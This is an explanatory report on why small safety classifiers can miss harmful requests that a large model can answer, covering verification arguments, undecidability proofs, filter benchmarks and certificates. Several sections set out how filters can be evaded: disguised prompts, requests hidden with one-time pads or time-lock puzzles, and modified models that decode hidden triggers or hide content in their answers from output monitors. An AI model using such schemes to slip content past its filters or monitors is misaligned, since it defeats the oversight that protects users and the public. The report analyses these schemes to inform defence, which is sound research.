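# When Recognizing a Harmful Request Is Harder Than Producing a Harmful Answer

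## What is being compared, and the usual order of difficulty

Companies that offer large language models to the public commonly run a much smaller AI system, called a classifier, beside the main one. The classifier reads users' requests, the model's replies, or both, and stops the exchange if it detects something dangerous. Using a weak system to guard a strong one depends on the assumption that recognizing a harmful request or answer takes less ability than producing the answer. This assumption holds for most of what people type into a chatbot. When it fails, the large model can write a harmful answer to a request in which the classifier detected nothing harmful.

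Suppose a user asks in plain English for instructions to make a nerve agent. A classifier can easily flag this request because both the weapon and the wish to make it are explicit, while writing correct instructions would require considerable knowledge of chemistry. Now suppose another user sends a word puzzle whose solution is a question about how long to boil an egg. A large model may solve the puzzle and give the cooking time, but a small classifier trained only on ordinary requests would see just a string of odd words. The question is harmless, but the order of difficulty has changed because the model can answer a question that the classifier cannot read.

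The *generator* is the language model that would write the answer. The *recognizer* is whatever judges a request or an answer harmful: a classifier, a model asked for a verdict, or a person. Many recognizers are guard models, which are usually small language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. A prompt filter judges the request alone, an output filter judges the answer alone, and an exchange classifier judges the answer together with its request. Requests and answers can deserve different labels, and some datasets record them separately. A *reversal* is a case in which the generator can give a useful harmful answer and the recognizer, at a fixed false-positive rate, misses it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the recognizer flags. It has to be fixed because a recognizer could otherwise avoid missing anything by flagging everything.

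Developers keep recognizers small to limit the extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a probe that needs very little computing screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic, which built the system for its Claude models, says it adds about 1% to the computing required. The probe reads the main model's internal activations, so it can use some of the generator's own processing of the text, which a separate guard model can't do.

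### Why checking seems easier than making

The belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes partly from computer science. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, checking is easier than solving for a large family of problems.

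Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that the principle applies well beyond formal problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, shoppers compare phones they could not build, and managers judge work in much less time than it took to do. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the conference rejects around three papers in four, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 62%. Still, reviewers agree more often than chance would predict, with roughly a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper.

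Language models show the same tendency. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that this is because a verdict is a choice among very few words, such as true or false, while an answer is a long sequence in which every further word adds to the difficulty. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on hard mathematics problems. Three models wrote solutions, human annotators marked each step right or wrong, and each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly, and only a few problems showed the reverse. A model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so only the difference between the scores is evidence that judging is easier.

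Some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how the effort of checking an answer compares with the effort of producing it. A Sudoku is far quicker to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could invent in a sentence would take years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for an exam. Training a classifier is preparation of this sort. Its makers work out beforehand what harmful requests look like, which makes it easier to recognize requests that resemble the ones they thought of.

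Leike names exceptions too, and these are more relevant to this report. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but deciding whether a given block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. He also warns that inputs constructed by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones.

### The program that halts

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued on a web forum about how widely the principle holds that checking is easier than producing. One participant pointed out that the usual intuition comes from problems in NP, a class that computer scientists define by the ease of checking, so saying that checking is easier there adds very little. As a counterexample, the participant noted that anybody can write a program that halts, meaning one that finishes instead of running forever, by having it print a single word, but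 no method can decide in every case whether an arbitrary program halts.

The person making the program needs only one example and may choose an easy one, while the person checking must deal with whatever arrives. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that as the number of correct answers grows, producing one gets easier, while checking may still require sorting borderline cases. Checking can also stay easy, however. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, and the last digit is enough to recognize any of them. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar view for grammars and parsing. Generation under tight constraints can be as hard as recognition or harder, and the lasting difference is that the recognizer's difficulty depends on the input it is given.

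The reply in the forum debate was that a customer who orders a program that halts, and receives one too complicated to check, can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The checker does not have to decide every case and can reject whatever it cannot verify. Many website operators already do this. They cannot easily tell whether a given piece of raw web code is safe, so they let visitors post only in a simple text format, and visitors lose almost nothing as a result.

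Critics of the reply answered that an adversary will look for a flawed program that seems clearly fine, so the checker won't know to send it back. Defenders responded that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. That helps a great deal in software review, where another reviewer, human or machine, can look for flaws. It helps less with chatbot requests, because calling a request "safe" means claiming that it has no harmful reading, and often nobody is there to point one out.

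Part of the disagreement was over what the claim is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later account of the disagreement, John Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, believes verification is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the slogan that verification is easier than generation. A deployed filter tests a third claim. The slogan compares two tasks for someone of equal ability at both, whereas the filter is a small system and the generator a large one. Checking could be easier than generating for any given mind and still be too hard for the filter.

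### What rejection costs

Rejecting work does little harm when the checker needs only one good program and can wait. But a chatbot's users each want an answer to their own question, nearly all of their questions are harmless, and harmless questions don't come with proof that they are harmless. Anthropic followed something close to the forum advice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company could not reliably separate dangerous biology from useful biology, so it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

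Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that all the safeguards together, including those for cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, which could still be tens of thousands in every million. In August, a retrained classifier cut the biology interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Most of the original biology interventions, then, had been on questions the company was willing to answer.

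Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's programming tool should expect about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the rules now permit searching for software vulnerabilities. Requests involving professional research in the life sciences still go to a weaker model unless the user joins a vetted program. Rejecting requests that can't be verified can be a sound policy for a narrow and very dangerous subject, but applying it to everything a user might write would mostly turn away people with ordinary questions.

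### Four things a recognizer can lack

A recognizer may miss harm because it lacks **computing power**. The text contains everything needed for a correct verdict, but the recognizer cannot work it out, as with the egg puzzle. A larger recognizer, or more time per request, would help. But a miss on disguised text does not prove that computing power was the problem. *Unread or Unenforced* (2026) distinguishes guards that never decoded a text from guards that decoded it and still returned "safe". More computing power does not help the second group, because their fault is in how they get from the content to a verdict.

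The recognizer may instead lack **context**, because the evidence is in an earlier message, another conversation or a different account. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages, so that the danger becomes clear only over time. A weaker recognizer with the whole history might catch such a case, which a stronger one that reads one message at a time will miss.

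Recognizing a harmful request can also require **knowledge of the asker's purpose**, which may not be in any text. In Anthropic's medical examples, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the development of the blood-pressure drug captopril began with isolating toxic components of snake venom. A researcher and an attacker can send the same words, so no amount of computation on those words can tell them apart, and an attacker can add a false explanation. Identity checks and vetted-access programs try to supply the missing information from outside the text.

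Finally, people may have no **agreed definition of harm**. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated whether the model's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A recognizer that copied one clinician perfectly would disagree with another on about a quarter of the replies. These were difficult conversations, and agreement is presumably higher on more obvious cases. But where experts disagree, someone has to choose a rule for what counts as harmful before anyone can count how many harmful replies a recognizer missed.

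A single request can have several of these problems at once. When the recognizer lacks computing power, the generator has an ability that the recognizer does not. When the recognizer lacks the requester's purpose or a definition of harm, the generator typically has no more information, but it can still write a correct answer about growing a virus without information about who asked or whether experts would object. Such cases still count as reversals when the answer is harmful and the recognizer lets it through, but a stronger classifier is the wrong way to fix them.

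### Counting misses and false alarms

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the recognizer flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a recognizer with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is then about 8%, since 90 of roughly 1,090 flags are right.

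If *p* is the share of items that are harmful, the general rule is:

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

The rarity in the example is realistic for some kinds of risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. These are signs of distress, not requests for dangerous help, so the figures indicate only the order of magnitude. Halving the example's false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise precision to about 15%. For comparison, Anthropic reports that its newer classifier system refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

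Test collections usually contain a larger share of harmful cases than this example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, which are language models that act through tools and have been taken over by an attacker's planted instructions. In the test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. At 16%, more than 99% of the flags raised by the recognizer in the example above would be right. The paper also reported the precision of its own detector at a 2% attack rate. The detector's AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.879, but its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled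 attacks moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

An operator facing numbers like these will want a stricter threshold, which lowers recall. A recognizer can therefore miss a disguised request in deployment that it would catch in the laboratory, where it can flag requests freely.

### Two scores on the same requests

Studies often report how well a generator answers harmful requests and, separately, how well a recognizer flags them. Suppose the generator can usefully answer 60% of a harmful set and the recognizer flags 70% of it. The recognizer misses 30%, and it is tempting to conclude that many requests are both answerable and missed. The two figures do not show that. Here are two ways in which 100 requests could produce them:

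| | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** generator can answer | 60 | 0 |
| **Case A:** generator cannot answer | 10 | 30 |
| **Case B:** generator can answer | 30 | 30 |
| **Case B:** generator cannot answer | 40 | 0 |

In case A, every missed request is also too hard for the generator, so there are no reversals. In case B, the generator can answer every missed request, so 30% of the set are reversals. The same pair of scores is consistent with any share of reversals from 0 to 30%. The share would be 18% if answering and flagging were independent, but there is little reason to expect that, since a disguise that makes the recognizer miss a request may also keep the generator from answering it.

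Separate scores guarantee some overlap only when the share of requests the generator can answer and the share the recognizer misses add up to more than 100%. If a generator answers 90% of the requests and a recognizer misses 30%, at least 20% must be reversals, meaning requests that the generator answers and the recognizer misses. This follows from arithmetic alone and doesn't depend on how either system works. It holds only if both scores come from the same set of requests, because scores from different sets put no limit on the overlap.

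To settle which task is harder, a study must score both systems on the same items and report the results item by item. *Prefix Probing* (2025) includes an experiment that starts this way. The researchers asked a model whether each prompt in a harmful set was unsafe, then had the same model respond to those prompts without added safety instructions. A full test would also have to grade whether each answer was useful, because a model that complies but writes nonsense has not produced a harmful answer, and require the recognizer to have a false-positive rate that ordinary users would tolerate.

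## Proofs about what filters cannot do

Experiments can measure how often a recognizer misses harmful requests, but they can't show whether some better recognizer would catch them all. Several groups of computer scientists have used proofs to address that question. Some proofs concern questions that no algorithm can answer, however long it runs. Others concern text that only its recipient can decode, or text that anyone can decode with more computing power than the filter has. All the proofs depend on assumptions about the generator, the filter and what counts as harm, and real systems often don't meet them.

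### Questions that no algorithm can answer

The oldest results are about computer programs. In 1987 the computer scientist Fred Cohen published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program is a virus. If a perfect virus detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the result is "not a virus", and does nothing if the result is "virus". The detector would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

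Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, is much broader. It applies to any property of what a program does, rather than what its text looks like, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs, because an algorithm that did could also be used to decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible. For example, given any program, one can write a second program that runs the first silently and then deletes a file if the first finishes. The second program deletes a file exactly when the first halts, so an algorithm that could always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a file could also tell whether the first program halts.

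A set of texts is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given text belongs to the set. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses this idea to determine when a perfect output filter can exist. The paper models a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden answer, *permissive* if it passes every permitted answer, and *exact* if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, and permissiveness alone by passing everything. If every finite text is a possible answer to some prompt, as the paper assumes, then an exact filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable.

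If an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids, the filter can run that algorithm. Conversely, suppose that an exact filter exists. To decide whether the policy forbids any given text, an algorithm can search through all prompts, and all the random choices the generator could make, until the generator produces that text. The search must end, because the generator can produce every text in response to some prompt. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the text to the filter, whose correct verdict settles whether the policy forbids the text. The forbidden set is therefore decidable.

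If the forbidden set is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, adding a list of those texts with the right verdicts would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable set. So a filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted text also passes infinitely many forbidden ones. This also applies to language models used as filters, because they are algorithms. Even a filter that makes random choices has some text on which it gives the wrong verdict at least half the time.

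### What undecidability leaves open

How much this matters depends on the policy. Amer and colleagues work through several kinds, and small changes in wording can move a policy from one side of the line to the other:

| What the policy forbids | Can an algorithm decide it? |
|---|---|
| Answers that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| Programs that delete a file within their first million steps | Yes, by running them for a million steps |
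| Programs that ever delete a file | No |
| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No |
| Messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to a harmful act | No |

The last row assumes an idealized reader who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues warn that the result is not a theorem about persuading people. Most requests that worry AI companies don't resemble any of the undecidable rows. Whether a paragraph contains workable instructions for a nerve agent is mainly a question about chemistry, and none of these proofs shows that it is undecidable. To prove that, someone would first have to define "workable instructions" precisely enough to fix the set of forbidden texts.

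Real chatbots also limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible answers is finite and an exact filter exists in principle. It could be a table listing every possible answer with the right verdict, but that table would be far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 fragments. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can take any length limit and produce a correct filter for it. They add that this does not show that a filter for any particular system is unavailable, or even that it would take a lot of computation.

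The most important caution is that the theorem sets no lower bound on the average error, so the infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that almost nobody will ever see. Whatever people ask a chatbot, some finite collection of texts makes up more than 99.9% of its answers. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else would never let a forbidden answer through, and it would wrongly block fewer than one answer in 1,000. The theorem allows such a filter for every policy but gives no general way to build one.

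But an attacker searches for those texts. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter one time in ten, then forbidden answers get through in at least one of every 100,000 uses, no matter how accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic. The same calculation holds for decidable policies, so this danger does not come from undecidability.

Some policies that are impossible to enforce before a program runs are easy to enforce while it runs. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but an operating system can refuse the deletion when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists when the harm consists of actions on a specified list and the monitor can see and stop every action. For AI agents that use software tools, this is a good reason to check each action just before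 it takes effect. Checking actions is much less useful for a chatbot, where the harm may come from the user reading the answer. Delivering the text is then the harmful action, so the monitor still has to judge the text.

Undecidability limits every algorithm, including the generator, no matter how much computing power it has, so it also has little to do with the filter being smaller than the generator. A generator can write a file-deleting program without being able to recognize every such program.

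### Text that only the user can decode

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had earlier applied Rice's theorem to filters for language models. They acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and real conversations have limited length, so they gave a second proof that works for texts of limited length.

One proof starts from the premise that encrypting a forbidden text does not make it acceptable if the recipient can decrypt it. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation a user asks for, and that the filter receives only the answer, with no information about which transformation the user can undo. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, so a harmless-looking answer might be the forbidden text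 in disguise. A filter that has to block every such disguise must therefore block everything, and the only other consistent policy is to permit everything.

The *one-time pad*, an encryption method that nobody can break without the key, makes this concrete. Suppose an operator has forbidden its chatbot to name the drink milk but allows it to name soda. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. To encrypt a word, add one secret number to each letter, and subtract 26 whenever the sum goes above 25. The answer that reaches the filter is RCOB, or 17, 2, 14, 1 in numbers. At least two words could have produced it:

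| Word | Letters as numbers | Secret key | Encrypted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILK | 12, 8, 11, 10 | 5, 20, 3, 17 | RCOB |
| SODA | 18, 14, 3, 0 | 25, 14, 11, 1 | RCOB |

Every four-letter word has exactly one key that turns it into RCOB. If the user chooses the key at random from the 456,976 possibilities and uses it only once, RCOB reveals only the word's length. A larger filter would do no better, because the text does not contain the missing information.

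An operator could still block answers that look like random letters, since few users need them. Glukhov and colleagues' proof allows for disguises that look like ordinary permitted text, but an attacker would have to choose a transformation that turns the model's answer into such a text. This is hard because the attacker usually won't know beforehand what the model would answer or which texts the filter permits. Glukhov and colleagues also describe a much stricter defense in which the model may reply only with templates that the operator has approved, such as a meeting request with blanks for the name and date. An encrypted answer would almost never match an approved template. A chatbot limited to these templates would be safer but would lose most of its usefulness.

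The proof depends heavily on what the filter is given. The key has to reach the model somehow, and if the user types it into the conversation, an operator who keeps the whole exchange also has the key and can decode the example above with four subtractions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not apply to a filter that checks requests and answers together. With the key, such a filter has the context that the output filter lacked, and at most it lacks computing power. It may still miss the forbidden word if it doesn't do the subtractions, but a better classifier could catch it, so the remaining barrier is the computation needed to decode it.

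A key can also stay out of the visible conversation. Cryptographic protocols let two parties agree on a secret number through public messages, and an eavesdropper could recover the number from those messages only by a very hard calculation. The barrier is again the amount of computation required, but the operator has an advantage over an ordinary eavesdropper because it runs one of the two parties, the model, and could look for the secret in the model's own computation. The model might instead have memorized a key that somebody planted in its training data. The operator's problem is then that the model has been tampered with, and reading the conversation will not reveal the key.

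### Puzzles with a fixed price

If computation is the barrier, it matters how much less of it a filter can use than the generator. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* using *time-lock puzzles*, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages that can't be read until later. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but opening it takes an amount of computation that its creator chooses. Anyone can open it by doing that computation, so unlike a one-time pad, it requires no shared secret.

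The 1996 version relies on repeated squaring. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, picks a starting number *r*, and publishes *n*, *r* and the number of steps *t*. The solution is the remainder left when *n* divides

*r* raised to the power 2^*t*.

A solver who does not know *p* and *q* has to square *r*, take the remainder, square the result, and continue for *t* steps. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so adding processors does not speed up the work. The creator knows *p* and *q*, which allows a shortcut for any *r* that shares no factor with *n*: replacing the huge exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

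A toy case with *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10 shows the difference. The solver works with remainders after division by 55 and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16, after ten squarings. The creator divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by 4 × 10 = 40, keeps the remainder 24, and computes 2^24, which also leaves 16. That takes five multiplications. If *t* were a billion, the solver would face a billion squarings, while the creator would still need only a few dozen multiplications. (The toy numbers soon repeat, which would give the solver a shortcut too, but real puzzles use primes so large that this does not happen in practice.)

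Nobody has proved that solvers have no faster method than repeated squaring. Cryptographers believe they have none because decades of work have not produced one. A large quantum computer would break puzzles based on repeated squaring. Newer time-lock puzzles rest on mathematical problems that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues proved their main theorem only for the repeated-squaring version.

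### Why a fast prompt filter can fail

In Ball and colleagues' Theorem 1, which is about prompt filters, an attacker hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A language model writes by using random numbers to choose each next word. Ball and colleagues designed a way of choosing the words that lets a reader with access to the same model recover the random numbers from the finished text. The attacker replaces those numbers with a time-lock puzzle and the harmful request, encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key. To anyone who cannot solve the puzzle in time, both look like random numbers, so the prompt looks like any other the model might have written.

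The generator in the theorem is a modified model built to handle such prompts. It recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. When it finds no hidden request, as with almost all innocent prompts, it behaves like the original model. The filter cannot run long enough to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Blocking both would turn away ordinary users.

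The required difference in speed is large. If the generator runs for about *t* steps per word, the theorem covers filters that run for much less than *t*^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that Ball and colleagues do not specify. If ε were one half and the generator took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take much less than a million. A guard model doing one-hundredth of the generator's work would take ten billion steps, far above that limit. If ε were close to 1, the theorem would cover slower filters too. Guard models are much smaller than the models they protect, and Ball and colleagues argue that their assumption therefore matches practice, but being a hundred times smaller is not necessarily enough for the theorem to apply.

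The theorem also proves only that *some* model defeats the filter. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course taught by one of the theorem's authors, explains that for any honest model there exists a malicious replacement that works with the hidden prompts, but it does not follow that a company's existing model would do so. An ordinary chatbot does not search its prompts for puzzles hidden in their wording. Ball and colleagues stress that the attacker and the model need not share a secret, so any user could trigger the behavior. But somebody still has to build the model that way, or training has to produce the behavior by accident.

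Ball and colleagues give two reasons to take such a contrived model seriously. First, an outside auditor often can't inspect a company's model, so the auditor needs a filter that works with any model. A single counterexample is enough to show that no fast prompt filter has this guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the second reason, which is that attackers have exploited security flaws that once seemed only theoretical. In 2016, thieves used such a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over 60 million dollars. The first reason is convincing for an auditor who wants a guarantee. The second is a reason for caution, but many theoretical weaknesses never lead to a theft, and one example doesn't show how often they do.

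The proofs become stronger if the model helps the attacker. Ball and colleagues show that when the model and the attacker share a secret key, even filters much slower than the model fail, as long as their running time stays within what cryptographers consider feasible. The same holds when the model publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, even though the filter can read that key too. These versions need weaker assumptions than time-lock puzzles, but they require a model that cooperates with people trying to misuse it. A related theorem about filters that reword prompts instead of rejecting them also requires such a model. In that theorem, the attacker marks the prompt with a hidden signal that survives the permitted rewording, and the model answers harmfully when it detects the signal.

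Theorem 1 does not rule out filters with computing power comparable to the generator's, because such a filter could solve the puzzle itself. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that such a filter might have weaknesses of its own, and that a trustworthy filter of that strength could simply replace the untrusted model. However, a model trained only to give verdicts would not necessarily write good answers, and an operator might be willing to pay for a second strong model in a few dangerous subjects. The theorem also does not cover filters that have access to the generator's internal state. A probe like the one in Anthropic's newer system might detect the request after the model has decrypted it.

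Checking the model's answers is another, simpler defense, because the modified model answers the hidden request openly. If the request was for instructions to make a weapon, the answer is a set of instructions in plain English, which an ordinary output filter may recognize easily. Hiding the request from a prompt filter is therefore not enough to defeat a system that also checks answers. Ball and colleagues' experiments with two guard models likewise used encoded prompts rather than the construction in the proof, so they do not test the theorem directly.

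### When the harm itself takes work to find

Theorem 2 is about output filters. Ball and colleagues concede that output filtering is easy if harmful answers are easy to recognize. The interesting case is an answer whose harm becomes apparent only later or after much work. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the plan, and the harm would appear only after the company had carried it out.

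The proof defines a measure of harm that represents what eventually happens in the world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, and computing it may take far longer than either can run. The proof then constructs a model that hides time-lock puzzles in its answers, and it makes the measure of harm depend on what the puzzles contain. Because creating a puzzle is much faster than solving one, the model can write harmful answers that a filter cannot tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs much longer than the model. This is an extreme case of a harmful answer being easier to produce than to recognize.

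This result, too, concerns some model, and also some measure of harm, which Ball and colleagues chose to make the proof work. It does not show that the harms companies try to prevent are this hard to assess. If a user needs readable instructions, a filter can look for the harm in the text. If the instructions are locked inside a puzzle, the user has to solve it, and making the puzzle harder for the filter also makes the user wait longer.

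Even so, the operator needs far more computing than the user. Suppose that opening a puzzle takes an hour of computing. A user who wants one hidden answer needs one hour. An operator who wants to rule out hidden content needs an hour for every answer that might contain some, and in the theorem's setting no faster test can narrow down which answers those are. With a million answers a day, that would be a million hours of computing every day. The operator would do better to train and inspect its model to make sure it does not hide things in its answers, which no output filter can do.

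Ball and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee that a filter using little compute will work against every possible model without looking inside the model. They do not prove that such a filter fails on any model now in use, or that one using more compute would succeed. Their theorems therefore don't establish their conclusion that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability.

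### Certificates for particular classifiers

Amer and colleagues show that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no single algorithm can take the code of any filter and decide whether that filter blocks them all. People can still prove things about a particular filter, just as engineers have long verified individual programs, including the core of an operating system, although no general method works for all programs.

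In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this with three classifiers they trained to detect toxic language, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier converts a text into a list of numbers. Its final layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Verifying all the earlier layers would be extremely difficult, so Kezins and colleagues verified only the final one.

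They ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each classifier, rotated the axes so that a box would fit tightly around the resulting lists of numbers, and calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box. This is easy because the lowest score is always at the corner where each number with a positive weight is as small as possible and each number with a negative weight is as large as possible. For example, if a list has two numbers with weights 2 and −1, and the first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1.5, the lowest weighted total is 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a score of about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box. If the first number could go down to 0.5, the lowest total would be −0.5 and the score about 0.38, so the certificate would fail.

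Every box failed, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried. Using several smaller boxes instead of one made no difference. A box can fail even if no real text is misclassified, because it also contains points that no text produces. But Kezins and colleagues found that some of the toxic texts they had started from scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. One such text is enough to make a box around all the samples fail, so running the classifier on the samples would have revealed the same problem. A successful certificate would have been more informative, since it would also have covered the points between the samples.

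Kezins and colleagues also calculated a less demanding certificate. They fitted smooth probability distributions to the toxic samples and computed how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the figure was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%. That result is of little use, however, because their reported precision and recall on 200 test texts imply that the lower threshold flagged 59 of the 100 harmless ones, compared with 6 before.

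A certificate also covers only the region that its makers drew. For Llama, the single box contained 23% of the toxic texts that were not used to draw it, so even a successful certificate would have missed most of the toxic texts in the test. Kinds of harm that are missing from the samples, such as weapons or self-harm, get no certificate. The proof also begins at the final layer, so it assumes that the earlier layers have placed a harmful text inside the region. An encoded request that those layers cannot decode may land outside it, where the certificate does not apply.

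## Experiments in which one model both judges and answers

Researchers can directly measure how often a real model answers requests that it could have recognized as harmful, which proofs cannot show. They ask the model whether a request is harmful, then send it the same request in a new conversation and see whether it answers. The model's size and knowledge are the same both times, so the pairing of a weak filter with a strong generator cannot explain a mismatch.

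Testing whether one model both judges a request harmful and answers it can separate two failures that a count of harmful answers would combine. If the model judges a harmful request harmless and then answers it usefully, that is a reversal within a single model. In the other failure, the model recognizes that the request is harmful but answers anyway. A filter made from the same model would have stopped the second request but not the first.

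### The generative AI paradox

The idea that a model might produce what it cannot judge was already popular in 2023, when Peter West and colleagues published *The Generative AI Paradox*. People usually find it easier to understand good work than to make it, and West and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language and image models. They compared models with people at producing answers or pictures, picking the right one from a list, and answering questions about a finished piece. The models often matched or beat people at producing, but did worse than people on the tests of understanding. West and colleagues suggested that training on expert work teaches a model to produce similar work directly, without the understanding a person would need first.

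This result does not show that models write harmful answers without recognizing them. The study compared models with people, and a model that beats people at writing and trails them at judging may still judge more accurately than it writes, as models later did on the mathematics problems in *Hard2Verify*. The 2023 tasks also did not involve harm, and the models are now very old. When researchers tested models on harmful requests, they often found models that recognized the harm and answered anyway.

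### The BELLS benchmark

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, introduced BELLS, the Benchmark for the Evaluation of LLM Supervision Systems. It has 990 plain prompts: 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful. The harmful ones cover eleven categories, from harassment and fraud to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with 30 in each. The researchers also made more than 5,000 disguised prompts by altering the text, wrapping the request in a story or role, or having another model reword it.

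They tested five commercial or open-source filters and six general models in January and February 2025. The general models got only a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. These are the shares of prompts that each system flagged:

| Recognizer | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
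| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo (filter) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (filter) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (filter) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| LangKit (filter) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

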